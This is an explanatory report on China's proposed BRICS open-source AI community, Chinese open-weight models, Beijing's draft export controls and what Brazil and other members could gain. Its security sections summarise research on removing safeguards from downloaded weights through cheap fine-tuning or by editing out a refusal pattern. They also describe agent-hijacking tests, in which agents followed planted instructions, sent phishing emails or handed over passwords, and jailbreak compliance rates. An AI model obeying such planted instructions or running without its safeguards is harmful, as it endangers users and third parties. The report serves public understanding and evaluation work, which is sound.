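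South Africa, another WAICO signatory, had other priorities for the summit. In its announcement of President Cyril Ramaphosa's visit, the South African Presidency summarised the agenda as people-centred development, trade and investment, financial cooperation and reform of the UN and international financial institutions, without singling out AI. But South Africa had promoted an AI for Africa initiative while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2025, so it would have reason to ask for places on Chinese courses for other African countries as well.

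Egypt has not signed the WAICO agreement but buys Chinese technology. In 2024 Huawei opened a cloud region (a group of data centres serving one area) in Cairo. The Egyptian government could benefit from Xi's offers of training or cloud services without changing its position on WAICO. Ethiopia has signed the agreement, and since 2020 has had a state AI institute that works on Amharic and other local languages. The country needs the training and outside computing power more than most members do, and could offer language data that Chinese developers would struggle to collect themselves.

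Iran, a late signatory of the WAICO agreement, probably has the strongest practical interest in an alternative host. American sanctions once led GitHub to restrict Iranian accounts, and a platform in China would not be subject to the same orders. Iran presented a prototype of its own national AI platform in March 2025. The war has since given its government more urgent problems and damaged its relations with the Emirates, which would also be part of any BRICS-wide project.

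### Steps since the speech

BRICS parliaments discussed AI again at a meeting in New Delhi on 27 October. The delegates repeated most of the ministers' wording from May in their joint statement, which IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) quotes at length. Like the ministers, they listed energy efficiency, science, economic growth and social good, and asked for particular attention to the Global South.

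The changes are small. The ministers had asked for better access to AI resources, while the parliamentarians wanted "equitable access" and added capacity building and knowledge. They made cooperation subject to "national priorities and applicable laws". They also called for strengthening "digital sovereignty" by protecting personal data and building "resilient national technological ecosystems".

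Open models could help with that last aim, since a country can build its own services on downloaded weights. A shared cloud or a platform run by one member fits it less well. China's delegation took part in the meeting, so Beijing evidently found the language acceptable. Chinese officials have also long defended each state's right to control its own networks. The AI passages that IANS quoted contain nothing about an open-source community, a host for it or any courses, but parliaments don't run such projects, and their statement binds governments even less than the leaders' declaration does.

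The delegates also referred to a "proposal to launch" the repository for digital public infrastructure, so India's project was apparently still at the planning stage too, six weeks after the leaders had welcomed work on it.

Members had taken a more practical step in July, before the summit, when they signed an agreement in Bengaluru to cooperate on standardisation. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) described it as the group's first collective move into setting international AI standards. Standards could matter to an open-source community because agreed ways of describing and testing models would let a user in Cairo compare one from China with one from Russia. The agreement also shows that India will sign technical documents with China within a group where both have a say.

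The China-BRICS AI centre in Shanghai is the institution most likely to run the courses Xi offered, given its experience. Xu Shan, an expert at the centre, told China Daily that it had held 55 events to match AI companies with customers and had trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries. That is an average of fewer than two officials per country in the roughly two years since China launched the centre. BRICS has only 11 members, so most of those countries are outside the group. The figures show that China can organise such training, but it would have to do much more of it before a ministry in Brasília or Jakarta noticed the effect.

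The same article quotes Jiang Tianjiao, who led the Fudan University report on BRICS and AI, on how members could combine their strengths. China would bring its open models and a complete AI industry, Russia and India their algorithms and talent, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa places to apply the technology. India and Russia have both spent public money on training their own large models, and may not accept a division of labour in which China supplies most of the models. Neither Xu nor Jiang mentioned the new community, which is unsurprising because China Daily published the article on the morning of 13 September.

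None of these steps launched the community. The training and matchmaking continue work that began before Xi's speech, and the standards agreement came two months before the speech.

### China's year in the chair

China takes over the BRICS chair in January 2027 and will host the 19th summit. In the New Delhi declaration, the other leaders gave China's presidency their "full support", according to Zhang. The phrase is a routine courtesy that the foreign ministers had also used about India in May, and it doesn't commit anyone to China's AI plans.

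Beijing is likely to return to AI governance at its own summit. Chinese state media have suggested that AI, the digital economy and green development will be among the main subjects, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform. These themes don't include a budget or a host for the community.

China has used the chair to change BRICS before. In 2017 it introduced the "BRICS Plus" format, which brought more developing countries to the summit. In 2022 it won the leaders' support for discussing new members, and they invited six a year later, under a different host. In the 2022 summit's declaration, the leaders also listed concerns about AI, such as privacy, bias and the effect on jobs, and encouraged members to work towards a common approach to governance. China can therefore use the chair to get a subject into the joint text, but the expansion took longer than its year as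 chair.

The chair could open the community early in 2027, invite developers and officials to try it, and ask the leaders to recognise it once it is running. China followed a similar sequence with the AI centre, which it launched three months before Xi presented it in Kazan. India would still have to agree to any joint wording. Communications ministers only "noted" the centre in 2024, and a similar verb for the community would let India withhold its endorsement without quarrelling with the host. If the leaders "welcomed" the community, or gave a BRICS working group a share in running it, China would gain considerably more than it did in New Delhi.

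## Chinese open models and the debate in Beijing over limiting access from abroad

A BRICS community will be useful only if it has good models to share, and most of those would come from Chinese companies. By the time of Xi's speech, those companies had published the strongest models that anyone could download. But China's commerce ministry had already been discussing whether foreigners should keep having access to the best ones, and a month after the speech it proposed export controls that would cover them.

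### From DeepSeek-R1 to the models of late 2026

Until 2025, developers who wanted an open model usually started with Meta's Llama. Alibaba had been publishing its Qwen models since 2023, but few people outside the field expected a Chinese company to give away a model close to the American state of the art, as DeepSeek did with R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then a leading "reasoning" model, in mathematics and programming. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely on problems whose answers a program could check, adjusting the weights to make successful attempts more likely. It also released six smaller models, made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, the smallest of which could run on a laptop.

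Most Chinese laboratories now publish their models' weights, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), and the practice has spread since R1. American companies have mostly kept their models closed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that they keep even their trailing models closed. This slightly overstates the case, since OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025, but by July 2026 Meta was preparing its first premium model, according to Semafor.

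The main Chinese releases of 2026 included DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing start-up Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3 as a rival to the best American models and reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. The releases continued after Xi's speech and Beijing's proposal of controls. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was available to download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

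### How many people use them, and how far behind they are

Analysts usually measure an open model's popularity by its downloads from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers. Hugging Face's spring 2026 review put the Chinese share over the previous year at 41%. The two figures may not be comparable, because each depends on how the analysts classify models adapted in one country from another country's weights. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a bank may download a model once and run it for years.

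OpenRouter is an American service that passes developers' requests to many AI models. In a December 2025 study, OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that Chinese open models had processed about 13% of the service's text over a year, and close to 30% in some weeks. The share among ordinary companies was probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who compare prices and switch models easily.

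Estimates of the gap in ability are more consistent. Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many test results into one scale and measures how long Chinese models take to match each level an American model has reached. In January 2026 it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months. In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a similar method and placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading models. Neither estimate covers Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or models that American companies have not released.

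The gap also varies by task. Webster cites a joint American and British government analysis that rated the leading Chinese models well behind in offensive cyber ability, the ability that worries governments most. A delay of several months matters much less for tasks such as translating official letters.

### Why companies give their weights away

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives a company only a temporary lead, and that publishing earns respect and attracts talented staff. R1 seemed to support this, because it made a little-known company famous within days. Webster thinks the attention showed other start-ups that an open release could help them find investors and employees. Releasing a model openly also attracts outside programmers, who adapt it to new hardware, report faults and build tools for it at no cost to the company.

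The shortage of chips is another reason to publish a model's weights. American export controls limit how many advanced chips a Chinese company can buy, and it needs them both to train its next model and to run the current one for customers. If it publishes the weights, a cloud company in São Paulo or Mumbai can run the model for local customers on its own machines. The developer loses that revenue but keeps more of its chips for training. Larger companies can also earn money indirectly. Someone who starts with Alibaba's Qwen, for example, may later rent computing from Alibaba's cloud business.

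The Chinese government has encouraged open-source AI. Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness", which Xi used in Shanghai, to China's 2017 national AI plan, which predates large language models. A State Council policy of August 2025 supported open-source communities and suggested that universities give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. Webster adds that cheap Chinese models put pressure on big American companies to lower their prices, which Beijing may welcome while Washington restricts China's access to chips.

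These reasons may not last. A company with enough chips to serve its own customers gains less from letting others serve them, and investors eventually expect a return. In October 2026 DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Alibaba already sells some of its strongest Qwen models only as a service. Foreigners could lose access to the best Chinese weights for commercial reasons, even if Beijing does not restrict it.

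### What officials discussed before the summit

In June and early July 2026, Chinese officials met leading technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The commerce ministry led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also attended. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, cites three people familiar with the talks.

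Two of the sources said the possible limits covered both closed and open models. The limits might apply only to future models. One source said officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. Neither the ministry nor the companies answered Reuters' questions.

Chinese lawyers had already proposed a system of this kind at a round table in May, a summary of which appeared in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or be available only within China.

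The sources said officials were worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity specialists that is very good at finding software flaws, and feared Washington might use it against China. The United States had also set a precedent in June, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most advanced models. It later lifted the order for the general-purpose model, Fable, but only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted similar power over what its own companies release.

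Keeping valuable technology at home was probably a motive too. In April the planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, and in June the government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology. Rebecca Arcesati, in DigiChina's collection of comments, could not tell whether the talk of export controls came from concern about dangerous AI or from fear of leaking know-how. A government worried about danger would test a model before release and might withhold it from Chinese users as well, while one worried about leaks would mainly want to keep it from foreigners.

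Webster doubts another common theory, that Beijing will act once open models help dissidents. The authorities already monitor the large platforms and require people to identify themselves online. Running a strong model at full capacity can also require millions of dollars' worth of equipment. Webster finds it more plausible that a cyber threat to China itself would change officials' minds. In August, Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

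At the time of the summit, official commentary suggested that China should restrict access to the most powerful features of its models, according to the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform's summary of the Japan Times report. Restricting features would be milder than withholding whole models. A company might publish a model for general use and keep back a version trained to find software flaws. But it is difficult to keep that ability out of the general model, because a model that writes code well also tends to be good at finding mistakes in it.

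### The export controls proposed in October

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that 23 are in AI, including large models, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks) and computing clusters. Companies would need a licence to export a restricted technology and could not export a banned one.

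Under the draft, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes at length, a large model would be restricted if it met any one of these tests:

- training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The first test sets a high threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek made R1 from a model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. R1 would also be below the size limit, but Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max would not, as Chan (2026) points out in *China moves to curb tech exports, including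 AI, citing national security risks*.

The ranking test matters most for foreign users because it covers the best models regardless of size. R1 would probably have met it in January 2025. A model comes off the list once ten better ones exist.

Foreigners' access to a restricted model would depend on how the company provided it. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the ministry's explanation gives most of the rules in this table, and Token Runner quotes the draft's ban on core data.

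| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves weights online that are already public | No control |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Licence required, but automatic |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Licence required, can be automatic |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells access through an app, a website or a programming interface | No control |
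| Exports a model trained on "core data" | Ban |

"Core data" is a legal category for information that the state considers vital to national security or the economy. The ministries also proposed banning exports of AI that writes malicious code by itself.

A company would need an ordinary licence to install a new model for one hospital in Jakarta, but would automatically get a licence to release the same model openly to the whole world. The ministry says this is meant to support open-source AI, and it promised that open releases could go ahead almost as soon as a company reported them. Companies would still have to report each release, which would give officials a chance to object privately or change the rules before the weights were public.

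The ministry also promised "more convenience and support" for exports that WAICO members need for training, sharing technology and making rules together. If the final version includes this promise, India and the other BRICS countries outside WAICO could find it harder to get restricted Chinese technology than members such as Brazil and Ethiopia. That would give the countries outside WAICO a practical reason to join.

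Officials defended the proposal partly on safety grounds, saying it would keep AI under human control. They also called it routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) put more emphasis on keeping core technology in China, now that the country exports technology as well as importing it.

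One duty took effect immediately, on 16 October, requiring companies to register before they export a listed technology. Within a week, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and the Chinese AI company MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish models openly and license them abroad. MiniMax confirmed its own registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange. As *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains, foreigners had been using DeepSeek's models long before this. Registration is not a licence, but the registrations show that the new procedure did not immediately stop open releases.

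Public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November. The ministries had apparently not issued a final list by early December, so the registration duty was the only new rule in force.

### Why published weights are hard to make safe

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control of the model, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Removing the safeguards also costs very little. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with dangerous requests, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which the company can monitor and change, but nobody can supervise training on a downloaded copy. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity.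 They could suppress it by editing the weights, with little effect on the models' other abilities.

How much this matters depends on what the model can do. A model that writes mediocre phishing emails adds little to what criminals already have, but one that finds serious flaws in a power grid's software could help attackers do a great deal of damage before the flaws are fixed. Defenders can use the same model to find the flaws first, and independent researchers can examine open weights more thoroughly than a service they reach over the internet. These are good reasons to publish most models. They are weaker for models with strong cyber skills, because attackers need only one unfixed flaw, and a small hospital may take months to install a repair.

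Export controls are also weak here because a company cannot publish weights for Chinese users only, since any of them could copy the files abroad. To keep an open model from foreigners, Beijing would have to stop the company from publishing it, or restrict it to approved users in China and accept that a copy might leak. Either way, Chinese universities and start-ups would lose some of the openness that the government wants them to have.

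### The European Union's approach

The European Union has already passed a law, the AI Act, on how open a powerful model may be. Stan explains that the Act exempts providers of open models from giving technical documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model, and from appointing a representative in the EU, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Chinese draft. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

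A developer can still publish the weights of a systemic-risk model in Europe if it meets these duties. The Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, so Moonshot or DeepSeek could fall under it. The Chinese proposal mainly concerns whether technology leaves the country. The commerce ministry cited safety as a reason for it but described no test that a model must pass to get an automatic licence. If officials approved every open release on request, they would gain a record of what companies published without making any of it safer.

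The European rules also have a gap, because a provider that reports an incident and publishes a corrected open model cannot make people replace the old one.

### If the best models stay open

If the ministries adopt the draft and approve open releases as readily as they have promised, the BRICS community could offer the newest Chinese weights on the day they are released. This would fulfil most of Xi's promise. Universities in other member countries could study and adapt the same models that Chinese laboratories use, and joint language-model projects could start from the best available version. A company would not need a new licence to help a ministry install weights that were already public.

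Members would keep the models they had already downloaded, but they would still depend on the Chinese government or Chinese companies for access to each new one.

This case fits the evidence up to early December fairly well. Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and the ministries' draft treats open releases favourably. But the draft also makes it possible to tighten the rules later without banning open source in general.

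### If only older or smaller models are open

Beijing could make the licences for restricted models harder to get, or tell companies informally to wait. The community would then have models with fewer than two trillion parameters that rank outside the world's top ten. The ministry has promised in its published answers to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, so a model might become freely available after a year or so.

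If the best Chinese models are about eight months behind the American ones and Beijing holds them back for another six, foreign users of open Chinese models would be about 14 months behind the best American models. They could still translate documents, search archives and build simple assistants, but they would have more trouble with difficult programming or with defending their networks against attackers who use newer models. American and European open models would become more attractive, and the case for a Chinese-led community would weaken.

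Xi would not have broken his word, because he did not promise any particular model. The courses and much of the work on applications could go ahead. The offer to develop models together would lose more of its value, because foreign partners would be improving systems that Chinese companies had already replaced. Semafor made a similar point in July, writing that the restrictions under discussion could undermine Beijing's claim that its open models help poorer countries develop.

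### If foreigners can use the best models only on Chinese servers

Under the draft, companies need no licence to sell access to a restricted model over the internet. Beijing could therefore stop the publication of the strongest models' weights and still let BRICS members use those models through an app or a programming interface. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, notes that this distinction could allow Chinese companies to keep expanding abroad while the government gains more oversight of technology transfers.

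Hosting is the safest of these arrangements against misuse, because the company can keep its safeguards in place and cut off an attacker. A small ministry would also not have to pay for its own machines. But the models would not be open source, or even open-weight, and members would depend on the company as customers of any closed model do. Hosted access would fit the "open ecosystem" that Xi also promised, but it would fall well short of an open-source community.

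As a compromise, a Chinese company could run the model in its own data centre in Brazil or Indonesia, for which the draft would allow an automatic licence. Records could then stay in the country, although the company would still control the model. The company would also need enough chips to serve the users itself, and a shortage of chips is one reason Chinese companies began giving away their weights.

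## What other members could gain from Chinese open models, and what they would depend on

Brazilian universities and companies can already download Chinese open models, whether or not Beijing builds the BRICS community. How much they gain depends largely on resources the models don't include, above all computing hardware, good text in Portuguese and people who know how to use both.

### The benefits Brazilians expect

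Luca Belli directs the Center for Technology and Society at the Getulio Vargas Foundation's law school in Rio de Janeiro. Belli told Fischer (2026), in *China quer ampliar IA aberta no BRICS*, that Brazil could use Xi's proposal to develop its own technology and train specialists. The benefits would depend on the terms, and Belli wanted Brazil to help decide how the community works. The benefits would also depend on which components China shares, according to *China Wants to Expand Open AI in BRICS*, a summary of the interview by the BRICS Information Sharing & Exchanging Platform. With only the weights, Brazilian engineers could adapt a model but would not learn how to build the next one.

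Clécio Roque de Bom, a physicist and AI researcher in the Brazilian Academy of Sciences, was more enthusiastic. In Xinhua's *Brasil ve en la IA una oportunidad para fortalecer la innovación* (2026), he said that offering models openly allows Brazil and China to cooperate as equals. Researchers can adapt the models to their own projects and do original work with Chinese colleagues. He also wanted the governments to pay for large joint projects, because contacts between individual researchers tend to stay small. Xinhua is a Chinese state agency and had reason to choose a friendly interviewee, but Brazilian scientists can test for themselves whether they can adapt the models.

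The evidence that Chinese models are cheap has become stronger over the past year. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found an American model that cost about 35% less than DeepSeek's best for comparable results, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than other models of similar ability. A Mozilla report that September also called Chinese open models drastically cheaper than American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. These comparisons mostly cover the price of using a model over the internet. An organisation that runs its own copy pays no fee per answer but has to buy or rent the hardware.

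A hospital that runs its own copy of a model also keeps patient records in Brazil, which makes it easier to comply with the country's data protection law. Bian expects AI to help countries with few doctors by supporting diagnosis and remote consultations. Brazilian mining companies already use AI to predict when machines will fail, according to Jiang. That work relies mostly on sensor data and small specialised models, so a free language model would add little.

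### Two adaptations of Qwen

In 2025 the Brazilian company Amadeus AI published Amadeus Verbo, a family of Portuguese models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The company trained them further on about 600,000 instructions and answers in Brazilian Portuguese, and said it wanted to show how easy such work is when data and computing are available. Qwen2.5 already handled Portuguese, so Amadeus had a much better start than a team working in Amharic would have.

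Amadeus then put its own models online for anyone to download. An open-source community is supposed to encourage this kind of exchange, but here it happened without one. The release shows that a small Brazilian team could adapt a Chinese model, but not how many schools, courts or companies use the result.

K2 Think, the Emirati model built from Qwen, has 32 billion weights. Its developers reported a score of about 91% on a difficult American school mathematics competition. On Cerebras hardware it produced around 2,000 tokens a second, many times faster than usual. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that some of the test problems had been in its training data and that the comparisons with rival models were unfair. The model was still fast and publicly released, but it was probably less capable than its developers claimed.

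### How much hardware a model needs

The number of weights in a model sets the minimum memory a machine needs to run it. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves 128 gigabytes for everything else.

One byte per weight is a realistic assumption. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested a one-byte version of the model, which also seems to be what Z.ai serves to its own customers. CAISI checked that the compression did not noticeably reduce the model's scores.

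Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so storing them at one byte each takes 2,800 gigabytes of memory. At 141 gigabytes per chip, that requires 20 chips, or three servers, since the chips usually come in servers of eight. At half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1,400 gigabytes and fit on two servers, perhaps with some loss of quality. Large models of this kind use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computation but little memory, because the next token may need different ones.

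The table gives rough costs at American prices from 2025, before import taxes, which can add a lot in Brazil.

| Model | Weights | Memory at one byte each | Suitable machine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 7.6 GB | desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card | $1,500–2,000 |
| K2 Think | 32 billion | 32 GB | workstation with a 48 GB card | about $10,000 |
| Example model | 1 trillion | 1,000 GB | one server with eight H200 chips | $300,000–400,000 |
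| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | three such servers, plus networking | $0.9–1.2 million |

A machine also needs working memory for the text it is processing. For each token, Qwen2.5-7B stores two sets of 512 numbers in each of its 28 layers:

2 × 512 × 28 = 28,672 numbers

At two bytes each, the values stored for one token take up about 57 kilobytes, so a case file of 30,000 tokens takes up 1.7 gigabytes. If ten clerks in a Brazilian court each load a file this long, the model needs 17 gigabytes of working memory, more than twice the size of its weights. The cheap desktop has about 8 gigabytes left after loading the weights, so it can serve three or four clerks at a time. To serve all ten, the court would need a card with more memory.

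Renting often makes more sense than buying. If an eight-chip server rents for $25 an hour, $350,000 pays for 14,000 hours, which is about 19 months of continuous use or seven years of office-hours use. A national agency that serves millions of people at all hours would do better to buy.

Brazil's AI plan, worth about 23 billion reais, could pay many times over for the machines needed to run Kimi K3, but a single university department could not easily afford them. Most departments can realistically choose between running a small model on their own computers and using a large one on somebody else's server.

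### What does not come with the weights

Electricity is a small part of the cost, but the supply has to be reliable. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, or 88,000 kilowatt-hours a year if it runs continuously. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $13,000 a year, plus cooling. Brazil has a large grid with plenty of hydropower, so supplying this power is manageable there. In parts of Ethiopia and South Africa, a hospital would also have to pay for batteries or generators to keep the service running.

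Good text in the local language is harder to buy. GigaVerbo, a Portuguese collection published in 2024, has about 200 billion tokens, or about 1% of the 18 trillion that Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5. That is enough to adapt a model but not to train a leading one from scratch. Specialised text is even scarcer. A model for Brazilian public clinics needs examples of how their doctors write notes, and only the health service can supply those.

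Engineers also have to install the model, test it on local cases, control who can use it and notice when it starts giving bad answers. They need to stay in the job, but private companies usually pay more than a Brazilian ministry can. Short seminars in China will not produce such engineers, so training them at home may be worth more to Brazil than access to any particular model.

Over several years, the dependence that matters most is on future versions. A downloaded copy goes out of date, and better models appear every few months. Beijing's proposed export controls could affect when foreigners get them. Belli (2025), in *Analysing the AI Sovereignty Debate through the Experience of BRICS Countries*, lists structural dependence on foreign technologies among the concerns behind AI sovereignty. Open weights reduce that dependence for work a country is already doing, but they do much less to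 help it produce the next model.

### American chips and Chinese clouds

A Brazilian laboratory that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia chips depends on China for the model and on the United States for the hardware. In October 2023 the US government extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to more than 40 additional countries, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025 it announced limits on chip sales to most other countries, including Brazil and India. The next administration withdrew that plan in May, before it took effect.

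Export controls mainly affect a country's future purchases. A server already in São Paulo keeps working, though its owner still needs spare parts and software updates. Russia and Iran are worse off because they must buy advanced American chips through intermediaries, at higher prices and without guaranteed support.

Huawei offers an alternative to Nvidia, but programmers have written most AI software for Nvidia's chips first, so a team that switches may have to adapt its tools and accept slower performance. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. A Brazilian bank with business in New York would take that warning seriously. China itself is short of advanced chips, so Huawei may not be able to supply every BRICS customer.

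A customer that uses a Chinese cloud doesn't need to buy chips, but gives up much of the independence that open weights provide.

| Arrangement | Who can see the data | Who can stop the service | Supplier needed for expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own server with Nvidia chips | the user | the user | Nvidia, subject to US rules |
| Own server with Huawei chips | the user | the user | Huawei, subject to Chinese rules and supply |
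| Server rented from a Brazilian company | the company, unless the contract and software prevent it | the company | the company and its chip supplier |
| Chinese company's cloud | the provider | the provider, or Beijing through the provider | the provider |

China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so a contract promising privacy may not be enough protection for a foreign ministry, though this hardly matters for a museum that wants to translate labels.

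The business magazine Estrategia & Negocios, in *China quiere liderar la IA de los BRICS* (2026), argued that Xi's package, including the proposed cloud platform, would let Beijing extend its technology across the Global South. That fits what Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a US House committee in April, that China is working on every layer of AI, from chips and computing to models and applications (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). A member that takes only the model weights can replace the Chinese model later and keep its other equipment, but one that also takes the cloud and chips would have to replace all three.

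### Tests for security flaws

The best-known public tests of Chinese models come from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. The department also runs the export controls against China, so it has a stake in the results. But CAISI describes its methods in detail, and its later results are more favourable to Chinese developers than its first ones.

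In 2025, evaluators at NIST tested DeepSeek models as agents in a simulated office and planted malicious instructions in the material the agents read, an attack called agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow those instructions. Some sent phishing emails or handed over passwords. In a separate test of jailbreaking, or wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

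Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI planted attacks with four malicious goals in emails, calendar events and documents. For each combination, it selected the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open models but fewer than the closed American ones.

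GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which evaluators asked it to build working attacks on a browser component without stating a harmful purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

Part of that difference comes from how CAISI ran the models. The American models had extra filters run by their companies, while the evaluators ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without a filter. This is the right comparison for a Brazilian hospital, which would also download the weights and have to add its own filter. It is a weaker guide to the service that Z.ai sells online.

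In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike tested whether mentioning subjects that Beijing considers sensitive affected the security of code written by DeepSeek-R1. About 19% of the programs had serious security flaws when the request mentioned no such subject, compared with 27% when it said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike found no evidence that DeepSeek had intended this and suggested it was a side effect of political training. Few Brazilian programmers will mention Tibet, but the result shows that an irrelevant word can make a model's code less secure without any visible warning.

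### Tests for political bias

CAISI measures political bias by asking questions on subjects such as Taiwan and checking how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points appear in the answers. In November 2025, CAISI put the average for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal rates in Spanish and Arabic.

The language of the question therefore matters a great deal. The Arabic result is reassuring for Egypt and the Gulf members. CAISI did not test Portuguese, Hindi, Russian or Amharic. Results in Portuguese might resemble those in Spanish, but a Brazilian education ministry should check before putting the model in schools. The test also looks for only one government's views, so it cannot show whether American models favour Washington's.

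Bias of this kind has little effect on software for predicting crop diseases. It matters more in a history lesson, a news summary or a briefing for diplomats, where a reader may not notice what the model left out.

### The warning from Washington

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared the models to equipment from Huawei and the Chinese drone maker DJI, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese telecoms equipment. The chairs argued that AI models would be even harder to find, because anyone can download, adapt and rename one.

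The chairs' best example is Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool. It built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, which became public only after an outside developer identified the Moonshot model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A Brazilian ministry could likewise buy software from an American or local firm without knowing it contained a Chinese model. The chairs want suppliers to provide an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product, and a government could ask for one whatever it thinks of China.

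Some critics see a deliberate Chinese plan to make other countries dependent. They have quoted researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some newer Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says that companies will ignore security for a lower initial cost and that China knows this well.

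The evidence on how much users depend on Chinese open models is mixed. The food delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system, but could end most of its other uses of Chinese models almost immediately. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Such companies are much freer to switch than a telephone operator with thousands of Huawei antennas, though a small ministry would find it harder than DoorDash would.

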